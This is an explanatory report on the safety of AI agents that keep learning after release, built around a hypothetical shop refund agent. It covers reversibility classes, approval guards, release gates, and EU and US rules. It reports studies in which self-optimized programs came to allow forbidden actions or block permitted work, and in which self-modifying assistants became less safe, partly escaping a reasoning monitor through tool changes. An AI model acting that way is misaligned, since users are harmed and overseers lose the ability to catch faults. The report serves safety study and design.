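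| New goals | The shop shortens its return period | A decision by people, which old ratings can't supply |
| Situations nobody foresaw | A new fraud looks like an ordinary complaint | A safe response to the first case, before any feedback arrives |

Only the first two rows clearly call for learning from new experience. In the third, people choose the new goal and must tell the agent. In the fourth, learning may help with the second fraud but not the first. Behdin and colleagues note that an agent may treat a rare disaster as impossible until it happens.

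Behdin and colleagues conclude that fixed policies "either degrade unsafely or require human intervention", and that both outcomes carry risks. They illustrate this degradation with a simulated pendulum that an agent has to swing upright and balance. In the ordinary version, saved copies of the agent's policy eventually did as well as an agent that kept learning. When the joint gradually rusted, copies that the researchers saved every 30,000 steps and ran without further updates hadn't learned to push hard enough, while the learning agent continued to do well over 250,000 steps.

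This is good evidence that an old policy can fail in a changing world, but much weaker evidence about safety, because a fallen pendulum harms nobody and the agent can always try again. The gap also depends on how quickly the joint rusts compared with how often the researchers save a new copy.

### Autonomous learning or supervised retraining

All of this supports updating agents, but it doesn't show that agents should update themselves. A company could respond to the same changes by collecting data from the frozen refund agent, then training, testing and releasing a new version.

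Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way to learn, but they object that people decide when and how it happens, which limits the agent to what people know. They think this matters most where people know little, as in exploring other planets, or where performance has no upper limit, as in stock trading. They also object to the performance lost between updates.

The size of that loss depends on how often the agent is updated. Suppose a new fraud costs the shop $200 a day until the agent adapts, and it is equally likely to appear on any day. If we ignore the time needed to detect the fraud and prepare a fix, the average loss is about $3,000 with monthly updates, $700 with weekly updates, and $100 with daily updates. Moving from monthly to weekly updates therefore saves $2,300, and moving from weekly to daily saves another $600. If each update carries some risk, and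 nobody has time to test the daily ones, the extra $600 may not be worth it.

Learning without human supervision is more attractive when conditions change faster than people can run tests and each mistake does little harm, as in Lyft's matching of drivers and passengers. Lyft still ran long experiments before relying on the algorithm everywhere. Behdin and colleagues themselves advise companies to monitor learning agents continuously and keep a fallback policy ready. They also cite the large literature on safe reinforcement learning as a sign that safety requires adaptation. But much of that work, including Moldovan and Abbeel's method for avoiding states from which an agent can't return, shows how to make learning less dangerous without comparing a learning agent with a frozen one that people update.

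*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares frozen agents with ones that keep learning. Language models repeatedly edited programs that decide whether an agent has permission to act. The original programs were correct but slow, because they checked the current permission at every request. Some edited versions passed every test and saved money by remembering an earlier answer and checking again only when a local record changed.

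Then the researchers changed the rules so that someone elsewhere could withdraw a permission without changing the local record. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimized, 22 now allowed forbidden actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to block permitted work, while Qwen3 Coder's programs and all the frozen originals remained correct. In this case, only systems that had adapted became unsafe, because their optimizations relied on an assumption about the old rules.

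The frozen originals survived partly because of the change the researchers chose. In another test, a new rule made every earlier program wrong, and the only safe response was to pause until an editor produced a correct one.

Zhang and colleagues also found that how a company handles updates matters as much as whether it updates. In a separate experiment with 48 editing histories, a system that ranked programs by their old test scores kept 22 unsafe programs in service, even though a correct alternative was already stored each time. Rescoring the programs with the new tests made all 48 selections correct on those tests, but additional tests still revealed three unsafe programs.

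Rejecting a bad update isn't enough if the current version is also bad. In the 14 cases where the program in service and both proposed replacements failed, returning to the correct original always restored safety, and keeping the current program never did. In the main study, a company that fully tested each version, or rolled back to one that passed the current tests, would have ended with correct programs and running costs more than 43% lower, not counting the cost of testing. These results strongly support supervised updating, at least on tasks where a program can check whether an answer is right.

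Such checks are harder for a self-driving car. *ContinualDrive* (2026) studies driving software that developers retrain on new road data. In half of the main runs with one planning model, the final version scored better than the deployed one when testers compared its planned path with recorded driving. But the final version scored lower on every measure from simulations in which the software's own actions affected what happened next. A release test based only on recorded driving would therefore have approved software that drove worse in simulation.

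### Frozen weights and changing behaviour

Critics of freezing can also challenge the second premise. A frozen agent still reads new documents, meets new customers and adapts within a conversation. If the shop raises the agent's refund limit from $100 to $5,000, a single refund can do 50 times as much damage, even though the agent's weights haven't changed. Tests run under the old limit are weak evidence of how the agent will use the new one. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore treat an agent's tools, permissions and specific knowledge as separate influences on what it does.

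This weakens the case for freezing but doesn't remove the advantage. Someone at the shop has to decide to raise the limit, so the shop can require a new test at that moment. An agent that learns may change after any conversation, with no decision to trigger a test. Changes in what customers ask affect both kinds of agent, but investigators can replay an old case on a frozen agent and be sure that the agent hasn't changed too.

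Frozen agents also start with faults. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of personal assistants in a simulated workspace with emails, calendars, health records and bank details. One assistant in each pair could rewrite its instructions, memory or tools after feedback on ordinary tasks. The researchers then switched learning off and gave both assistants new tasks that they could complete safely.

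On the 720 final tests, the assistants that had learned made 316 unsafe mistakes and the others made none. This looks decisive, but the researchers had searched for tasks on which only the learning assistant failed, and kept those. The record of all the tasks they tried gives a better comparison:

| | Learned from earlier tasks | Did not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe attempts out of 3,435 | 1,105 (32%) | 833 (24%) |
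| Tasks on which only this assistant failed | 514 | 242 |
| Final tasks completed | 47.2% | 35.7% |

Assistants that never learned failed about a quarter of the time, and learning raised that rate by about a third. These figures probably overstate the difference, because the search kept revising tasks to make the learning assistant fail. They also don't measure how often either kind would fail with ordinary users. Still, they suggest that a company has to weigh a real gain in usefulness against added risk when the failure rate without learning is already high.

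### Rarer mistakes that cost more

Another reply is that a language model's prior knowledge means it rarely has to try actions blindly. For example, a refund agent doesn't need to pay a fraudster to learn that fraud exists. Behdin and colleagues think that prior knowledge helps an agent adapt early on but can't replace continued learning, because it reflects only what the agent encountered in training. Even if prior knowledge leads to far fewer mistakes, the total harm may grow if each mistake does more harm.

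| | Clumsy agent with small powers | Skilled agent with large powers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake per action | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Cost of a mistake | $10 | $1 million |
| Average cost per action | $0.10 | $10 |
| Average cost of 10,000 actions | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance of no mistake in 10,000 actions | Almost zero | 90% |

The skilled agent makes mistakes a thousand times less often, but its mistakes cost a hundred times more in total. It would have to reduce its error rate to one in 10 million to match the clumsy agent. An agent could plausibly be both more skilled and more costly, because companies give more authority to agents that have done well. A shop that let its agent refund kettles last year might let it negotiate with suppliers this year.

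The last row shows a problem for learning, because an agent learns quickly from feedback on small, frequent mistakes but very slowly about rare, ruinous ones. After 10,000 actions, the skilled agent will most likely have a perfect record, even if it has been using a dangerous shortcut. It would then have good reason to store the shortcut as a good lesson.

A frozen agent can make the same expensive mistake, so these numbers don't show that freezing is safer. They do show that a low error rate is a poor reason to let an agent learn freely, unless the company also limits how much a single error can cost.

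### Readable and opaque updates

Learning can also help the people who supervise an agent. If the agent stores what it has learned, they can read those records as well as its answers, and what it selects to store may reveal its priorities. It may be able to explain why it made a decision last month, whereas an agent without memory could only guess. People could also correct it soon after a mistake instead of waiting for the next version.

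These benefits depend on the kind of update. Subramani and Arike distinguish updates that people can read from opaque ones, and bounded updates from those that can carry an agent any distance from the version that testers examined. The refund agent could learn in any of these ways:

| | Bounded | Unbounded |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A file of at most 50 notes, which the shop clears every month | A growing collection of notes, instructions and tools that the agent writes for itself |
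| Opaque | A small set of extra weights, with a limit on how far they can change | Continual changes to all the weights |

Subramani and Arike consider opaque, unbounded learning the most dangerous kind, especially if many copies of an agent share what they learn. Testers can try out the worst notes they can think of on the agent with 50 notes, but they have no limit on how different an agent might become if all its weights keep changing.

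Even if an agent's notes are readable, someone has to review them. If 10,000 copies each write one note a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the work takes about 83 hours a day, or roughly ten full-time reviewers. The reviewer also has to recognize the danger, and Zhao and colleagues showed that lessons can make an agent less safe even when each one looks harmless. In the experiments of Das and colleagues, one assistant wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if the user asked, when it should have hidden them by default. A reviewer could easily overlook that in a page of working code.

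The same experiments included an automated monitor that read one model's written reasoning. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. The monitor caught about 90% of harmful outputs when the assistant had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when the assistant had changed its tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool. Das and colleagues trained the monitor partly on reasoning from assistants that had already learned, so a monitor trained only on the released version might do worse.

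Readable updates may also spread bad ideas to other agents sooner, because an agent can copy a text file much more easily than it can copy weights. Subramani and Arike nevertheless worry more about opaque memories that many copies share, because people would struggle to notice anything spreading through them.

It is unclear how much ability developers would give up by insisting on readable updates. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that a large context window and good notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. It says that attempts to update weights during use usually end in forgetting or very small changes. Another essay on the forum, *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, suggests that learning in the weights may be closer than people commonly think, which would affect safety research that assumes frozen weights.

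Subramani and Arike take a middle position. They think readable, bounded updates may be enough for most office work, but the hardest research, in mathematics or cancer for instance, might need unbounded changes to the weights. They think AI companies are somewhat unlikely to offer agents that learn this way to the public, although competition from openly available models could push them to. A company might instead keep the learning agent for its own use and release tested, frozen snapshots to customers. The exploration risk would then fall first on the company's own systems and on anyone those systems affect.

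## Technical and legal limits on learning after release

A company that lets an agent learn after release has to guard against bad actions, wrong lessons and the spread of those lessons. A sandbox is still the cheapest protection against bad actions, but the agent will first encounter some situations that call for uncertain actions after deployment. The company then has to decide which of those actions the agent may take on its own.

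### Classes of reversibility

Much depends on whether anyone could undo the action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action, and a program assigns each action to one of them before the agent carries it out. The last column applies these classes to the refund agent.

| Class | Can someone undo it? | Suggested rule | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing changes | Act alone | Look up an order |
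| R1 | Yes, exactly | Act, then notify someone | Correct the address on an order that nobody has packed |
| R2 | Nearly, at a known and limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Order a replacement that the supplier will take back for $5 |
| R3 | Only with a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Lock a customer's account |
| R4 | No | Never act alone | Pay an unfamiliar bank account |

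An action belongs in R1 only if someone has saved the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message doesn't undo it, because people may have read it. Giving money back isn't always enough for R2 either. If the agent wrongly charges a customer $500 and returns it a week later, the customer may already have missed a rent payment.

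The program puts any tool it doesn't recognize in R4. A company can move some edits into R1 by saving a copy first, but if the save fails, the edits return to their stricter class.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to software. Of the 203 tools that changed anything, they put 115 (57%) in R4. These labels are drafts. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, agreeing with 75 and choosing a stricter class for 67. Much of the disagreement came from unstated assumptions, such as assumptions about who might have seen a change.

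An undo command can also do damage. In one test, an agent edited a file, a colleague edited a different paragraph, and the agent then restored its saved copy. This erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit, but it had to leave the decision to a person when the agent and the colleague had changed the same line. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added. Whenever work was lost, the result matched the state before the agent acted, so it would have passed a simple check as a perfect recovery.

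### How often an agent has to ask

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted how often different rules would have paused the agents for approval. A simple rule that separates reading from writing would have paused them 1,895 times in 1,209 harmless runs. Their own guard is stricter about leaks. Once an agent has read any data, the guard treats every action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the company has approved the destination.

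The stricter guard would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, only nine more than the simple rule. It would have paused the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where the researchers could identify that action, while the simple rule would have paused it in 18. The stricter guard would have paused the additional 11 only because it treats visiting a web page as a possible leak.

That is a good trade-off, but both rules trigger many approval requests. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished under the guard without a request. The replay can't show whether people would read so many requests carefully. Even careful approval is a weaker safeguard than having a mentor choose the action.

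### Matching the check to the action

An agent that asks only when it is unsure would ask less, but it would treat a doubtful search and a doubtful bank transfer alike. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, weigh the possible harm as well. For each proposed action, their program estimates p̂, the chance that the action is wrong, and ĉ, the harm it would do if wrong, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then picks the check, m, with the lowest cost:

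J(m) = γₘp̂ĉ + λk(m) + μq(m).

Here γₘ is the share of errors that survive the check, k(m) is the computation it uses, q(m) is the trouble it causes people, and λ and μ set how much those last two quantities matter. The available checks depend on whether a change can be reversed. A sandbox trial suits a reversible change, while an irreversible one can go to a person for review.

The simulation assumes that an automated second look misses 42% of errors, a trial run misses 15% and human approval misses 4%. With its standard weights (λ = 0.02 and μ = 0.015), it treats three actions differently even though each has a 20% chance of being wrong. The harm scores are invented for the shop, and the simulation chooses the option with the lowest cost in each row.

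| Action | Harm if wrong | No check | Second look | Trial run | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 0.05 | **0.010** | 0.024 | | |
| Correct an address | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.054 | **0.045** | |
| Pay an unfamiliar account | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.087 | | **0.060** |

Zhang and colleagues compared several rules on 20 simulated data sets, each with 6,000 tasks of 20 actions. They counted a task as harmful if at least one action went wrong with a harm of 0.45 or more. Every rule below except the first used the same amount of computing for checks.

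| Rule | Harmful tasks | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 0% |
| Check the most uncertain actions | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Check the actions with the highest p̂ĉ | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL, with second looks only | 15.5% | 0% |
| CASEL, with a risk budget | 11.8% | 4.3% |

Taking harm into account roughly halved the number of harmful tasks. Zhang and colleagues credit most of CASEL's gain to matching the check to the action's reversibility, because harm more than doubled when only second looks were available. But that comparison also removed the two strongest checks, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better checks and how much from assigning them well.

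CASEL's more elaborate formula did not reduce harm more than a simple ranking by p̂ĉ, but it required fewer approvals. If the refund agent took 50,000 actions a day and the same shares of actions needed approval, CASEL would send about 4,350 to clerks and the simple ranking about 6,300. At a minute each, CASEL would require nine full-time clerks and the simple ranking 13.

Some errors come from not knowing what the customer wants, and a second look rarely helps with those. In a variation where 10% of actions had this problem, letting the agent ask a clarifying question cut the share of harmful tasks from 18.5% to 8.4% with the same amount of computation. A company that trains its agent to ask fewer questions, as Cursor did, could lose some of this protection.

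All these results depend on assumed figures. When Zhang and colleagues made every check half as effective, the share of harmful tasks under CASEL rose to 21.0%. When the program estimated every chance of error at half its proper value, the share rose to 16.6%. A learning agent could itself cause such underestimates, because the program calibrates its estimates on past actions and they go out of date when the agent changes. An agent that has stored a dangerous shortcut as a success may also appear more confident when it uses the shortcut again.

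### A risk budget that made things worse

Small risks add up over a long task, and CASEL has an optional budget that limits the total. Using the budget raised the share of harmful tasks from 7.0% to 11.8% with the same amount of computing. The budget keeps a running sum of p̂ĉ for the actions that the agent takes without a check. When the next action would push the sum above 0.08, the program checks that action.

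The budget failed because, once the sum reached its limit, the program began checking low-risk actions late in the task. The refund agent might reach its limit after a few routine cases, and the program would then check every order lookup, leaving less computing for the next payment.

The budget's mathematical guarantee was also weaker than it looks. Expected harm from unchecked actions stays within the budget if every entry is at least as large as the true expected harm. But even accurate estimates are sometimes too low, and in the simulation they were too low for 54% of unchecked actions. The budget also left out the harm that got past the checks, which was about half of the total.

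This is evidence against rationing estimated risk, but not against spending limits. If a shop caps refunds at $5,000 a day, it can't lose more than that in daily refunds, however badly the program estimates risk.

### Shields and constraints

One older way that reinforcement-learning researchers limit what an agent may do is a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions during both training and use. Its designers write a precise safety rule and a model of how actions change the environment. The program computes the set of states from which the agent can always keep to the rule and blocks any action that could lead outside that set. For a water tank, the shield would close the inlet valve before the tank is full, because the valve takes a few seconds to shut.

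A constrained Markov decision process keeps the usual reward, r, and adds a separate cost, c. Training then looks for the policy that gets the most reward while keeping the expected cost within a limit, d:

maximize E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d,

where γ is the discount factor. A common method subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward and raises the penalty whenever the agent goes over the limit.

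Because the limit applies to an average, it can allow rare disasters. If the shop accepts an average loss of $5 per case, a policy that loses $50,000 once in every 10,000 cases meets the limit exactly. The agent may also have to cause some losses before it learns what they are. Many methods satisfy the limit only after training ends.

Both approaches work best when designers can list the states, actions and costs, as they can for some of the refund agent's work. For example, a shield can easily stop a customer from getting back more than they paid. But nobody has a formal rule for "don't mislead the customer", or a model that predicts what a stranger will do after reading a message. A general-purpose agent can also take actions the designers didn't list, by writing new code or connecting a new tool.

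### Checking a lesson before the agent uses it

Blocking a bad payment doesn't stop the agent from learning that payments like it are safe. The shop can guard against that by holding each lesson until it knows how the case really ended. A five-star rating arrives within minutes, but evidence of fraud may take weeks. Suppose the shop holds every refund lesson for 30 days, which delays the good ones too, and 80% of the frauds it eventually discovers come to light by then. It can reject the lessons from those cases, but lessons from the other 20% get through, along with lessons from every fraud that nobody discovers.

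Whoever judges the outcome should check the payment record as well as the customer's thank-you message. Otherwise they will approve failures the customer missed, as Kongsilp's judge did. Filtering out obviously bad examples can also leave subtler bad ones, as it did for Williams and colleagues.

Another check is to run the agent on the same set of fraudulent claims with and without the new lesson, and reject the lesson if the agent pays more of them with it. This catches lessons that are harmful on their own but can miss those that do harm only in combination, and 50 lessons already make 1,225 pairs to check.

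The shop can save effort by sorting lessons by subject. A note that a certain kettle leaks at the lid is a claim about a product, so an automated check may be enough. A note that regular customers don't need receipts weakens a safeguard, so a person should decide whether to keep it.

### What a release gate can prove

A release gate tests the whole updated agent. Its power depends on the number of tests. Suppose an agent has a failure rate of p and testers run n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

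(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 |

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, testers therefore need about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 474,000 in all. A company that releases a version every five hours, as Cursor did, would need 1.44 million such trials a day, which would cost $72,000 at five cents each.

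Small tests can also mislead. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a ranking of models that changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500. Even a model that passed all 36 could still have a failure rate of about 8%.

The formula also assumes that each trial is independent and resembles real use. If testers reword 100 situations 3,000 times each, they have 300,000 trials but may learn little more than they would from the original 100 situations. A gate used many times will also let some bad versions through. A version that fails once in 100,000 cases on average has a 5% chance of passing 300,000 trials. If training produced 20 such versions, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would pass.

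Testers can use fewer trials if they know which situations are dangerous. Suppose serious failures happen only when the agent pays an unfamiliar account, which it does in 1% of cases. An overall failure rate of 1 in 100,000 then means a rate of 1 in 1,000 among those payments, so 3,000 trials of such payments without a serious failure are enough. These trials would not detect failures in the other 99% of cases.

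### Limiting the spread

The strictest way to limit the spread of a lesson is to use it only with the customer it came from, but the agent then has to learn everything again for each person. If 5,000 people complain about a new fault in a kettle, and the agent mishandles each person's first complaint, it gives 5,000 bad replies. Shared memory might have prevented nearly all of them. Separate memories also don't protect a customer whom the agent has learned to manipulate, because that harm doesn't require the lesson to spread to other customers.

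A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users first and expands if nothing goes wrong. With 10,000 cases a day, a 1% stage covers 100 cases. A day without failures shows only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. At the scale of Cursor's Tab, a 1% stage handles 4 million requests a day and reaches 300,000 in under two hours. But the company is exploring on real users, and it learns only about failures that someone notices.

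Logs and rollback limit the damage after a bad version or lesson gets through. The log should record which version took each action and which notes it had read. Rollback restores an earlier version, but restoring last week's copy of a memory store also erases every good lesson learned since. If the log is detailed enough, the shop can remove only the bad lesson and what came from it. The shop can also use the log to identify which customers to contact.

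### One refund from start to finish

These limits would work together roughly like this if a customer reported an unfamiliar fault in a new $300 kettle and asked for the money in a bank account that the shop had never paid:

1. Before release, the agent has practised on simulated frauds with a dummy payment system. None involved this fault.
2. The agent looks up the order without asking anyone, because this changes nothing.
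3. It proposes the bank transfer. The program puts the payment in R4 and sends the case to a clerk. The clerk sees the evidence and a choice of remedies, not just an "approve" button, and refunds the original card.
4. The agent drafts a note that this fault is genuine and deserves a prompt refund. The shop holds the note for 30 days, and no dispute appears.
5. A reviewer reads the note because it concerns payments. The agent then handles 3,000 risky test cases correctly with the note in its memory.
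6. One copy in every hundred reads the note for a week, which covers about 700 cases. Nothing looks wrong, so every copy gets it. The agent may now make these card refunds within a daily limit.
7. Two months later, the manufacturer reports that the fault doesn't exist. Customers have been copying a story from an online forum.

The log shows that the note led to 40 refunds, worth $12,000 in total. The shop deletes the note, finds two others that a tidying program derived from it, and recovers what money it can. The clerk made a reasonable decision, and each test checked what the testers had meant it to check. The daily limit kept the loss small, and the log let the shop find the cause. But none of the checks could correct a false belief that the clerk and the reviewer shared and that was built into the test cases.

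### European rules for systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act's rules for systems that change through use apply only to high-risk systems. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the main high-risk areas, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services and law enforcement. An agent that ranks job applicants falls within these areas, but one that processes retail refunds probably does not.

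In high-risk systems that continue to learn, biased outputs can influence later inputs. The Act's Article 15(4), set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires developers to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk of such feedback loops and to deal with any that remain. For example, if a hiring system ranks graduates of one college too low, the company hires few of them. The training data includes results only for people the system recommended, so the next round of training contains few examples of these graduates succeeding, and the low ranking continues.

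This rule is meant to keep a system from learning the wrong lessons. It doesn't directly address the harm an exploratory action does the first time it is tried, such as when a system rejects a good applicant to see what happens. The Act's separate requirements for risk management and human oversight would have to cover that harm.

A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. A substantial modification requires a new one. Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43*, a change to a learning system doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that the provider must also have assessed the change at that point.

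*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) concludes that learning from users can avoid counting as a substantial modification if it stays within the limits of the original risk assessment. In one example, a retailer retrains its hiring system on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the system's accuracy may shift between demographic groups. Whether the retraining is routine maintenance or a substantial modification depends heavily on what the first assessment covered, so providers can choose strategically how broad to make that assessment. For most high-risk areas, Article 43 also lets providers carry out the assessment without an outside body.

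These duties are not yet in full effect. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which, according to the law firm Cooley, entered into force on 27 July 2026. In the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the part of the Act that contains Article 15 applies from these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the listed areas, such as employment and education.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices.

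The postponement doesn't list the part that contains Article 43. But a conformity assessment checks a system against requirements that are postponed, so the exception for learning has little practical effect until those requirements apply.

The Omnibus also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly. That paragraph has no rule on whether months of learning count as a change of design. In June 2026, when Schnurr wrote, the EU's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

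### American plans for medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar idea for medical devices. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the agency authorize a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one.

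In guidance for AI devices finalized in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The description should cover whether changes happen automatically and whether every copy of the device gets the same changes. For example, a company that sells software for finding fractures might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release an update only if the software still finds 95% of the fractures in a fixed test set.

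A plan for updating one device can leave out the effects on another. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and other systems use that score to advise on anaesthetics and set alarm levels on the ward. The maker of the first system updates it under its plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The ward alarms may now work less well because their maker tested them with the old scores. This can happen even though the alarm system itself is unchanged and no single change counts as substantial.

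### Specifying an agent's learning in advance

The European and American rules work well for the fracture software, which has one kind of input, one kind of output and a score that testers can measure again after each update. Planning changes in advance is much harder for an open-ended agent. The refund agent's developer can't list what the agent will learn, because the agent is allowed to learn so that it can handle situations the developer didn't foresee.

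The developer can instead specify limits, such as allowing at most 50 readable notes, forbidding any note that changes a payment limit, and requiring every update to pass a fixed set of fraud tests. Such a plan would at least be precise enough to check. But notes that look harmless can still make an agent less safe, and the fraud tests would rule out common failures far more easily than rare ones. Writing such a plan would be even harder for an agent that continually changes all its weights.

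General-purpose systems pose a further problem under the EU rules because, as Schnurr points out, they usually have no initial conformity assessment and so no approved baseline to compare a change with. For example, an AI office assistant might drift into a high-risk use because staff keep asking it to compare job applicants. The Act makes a company responsible for a high-risk system when that company changes the system's purpose, but this rule fits poorly when the new purpose emerges from the agent's own behaviour.

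Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, gives an example of how hard it could be to assign blame. A developer trains a model not to discriminate, a software company adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually makes it discriminate against clients. The insurance agent who caused the change probably can't test for it, and the developer, who could, no longer controls the model. Regulators could respond by monitoring each customer's copy, which would raise privacy concerns, or by limiting the ways developers let their models change. The second option is closer to the plans the FDA already accepts.

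### When company frameworks call for new tests

AI companies also publish safety frameworks that set out when they test their models for dangerous abilities. Versions from 2024 and 2025 had triggers that could apply to learning after release, though the companies designed them mainly for new models and upgrades:

- Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model.
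- OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covered new frontier models, updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in ability, and major changes in how people could use a model, if those changes made its earlier report no longer reasonably applicable.
- Anthropic's policy of May 2025 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

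A time limit can catch slow changes that no single update reveals. But at one version every five hours, a company would release about 875 versions in six months. OpenAI's trigger has no such delay, but it depends on someone noticing that the old report no longer applies. None of these triggers measures drift directly. A company could add a trigger that does by testing a sample of its deployed agents every week and repeating the full assessment whenever their results differed by a set amount from those of the version it first approved.
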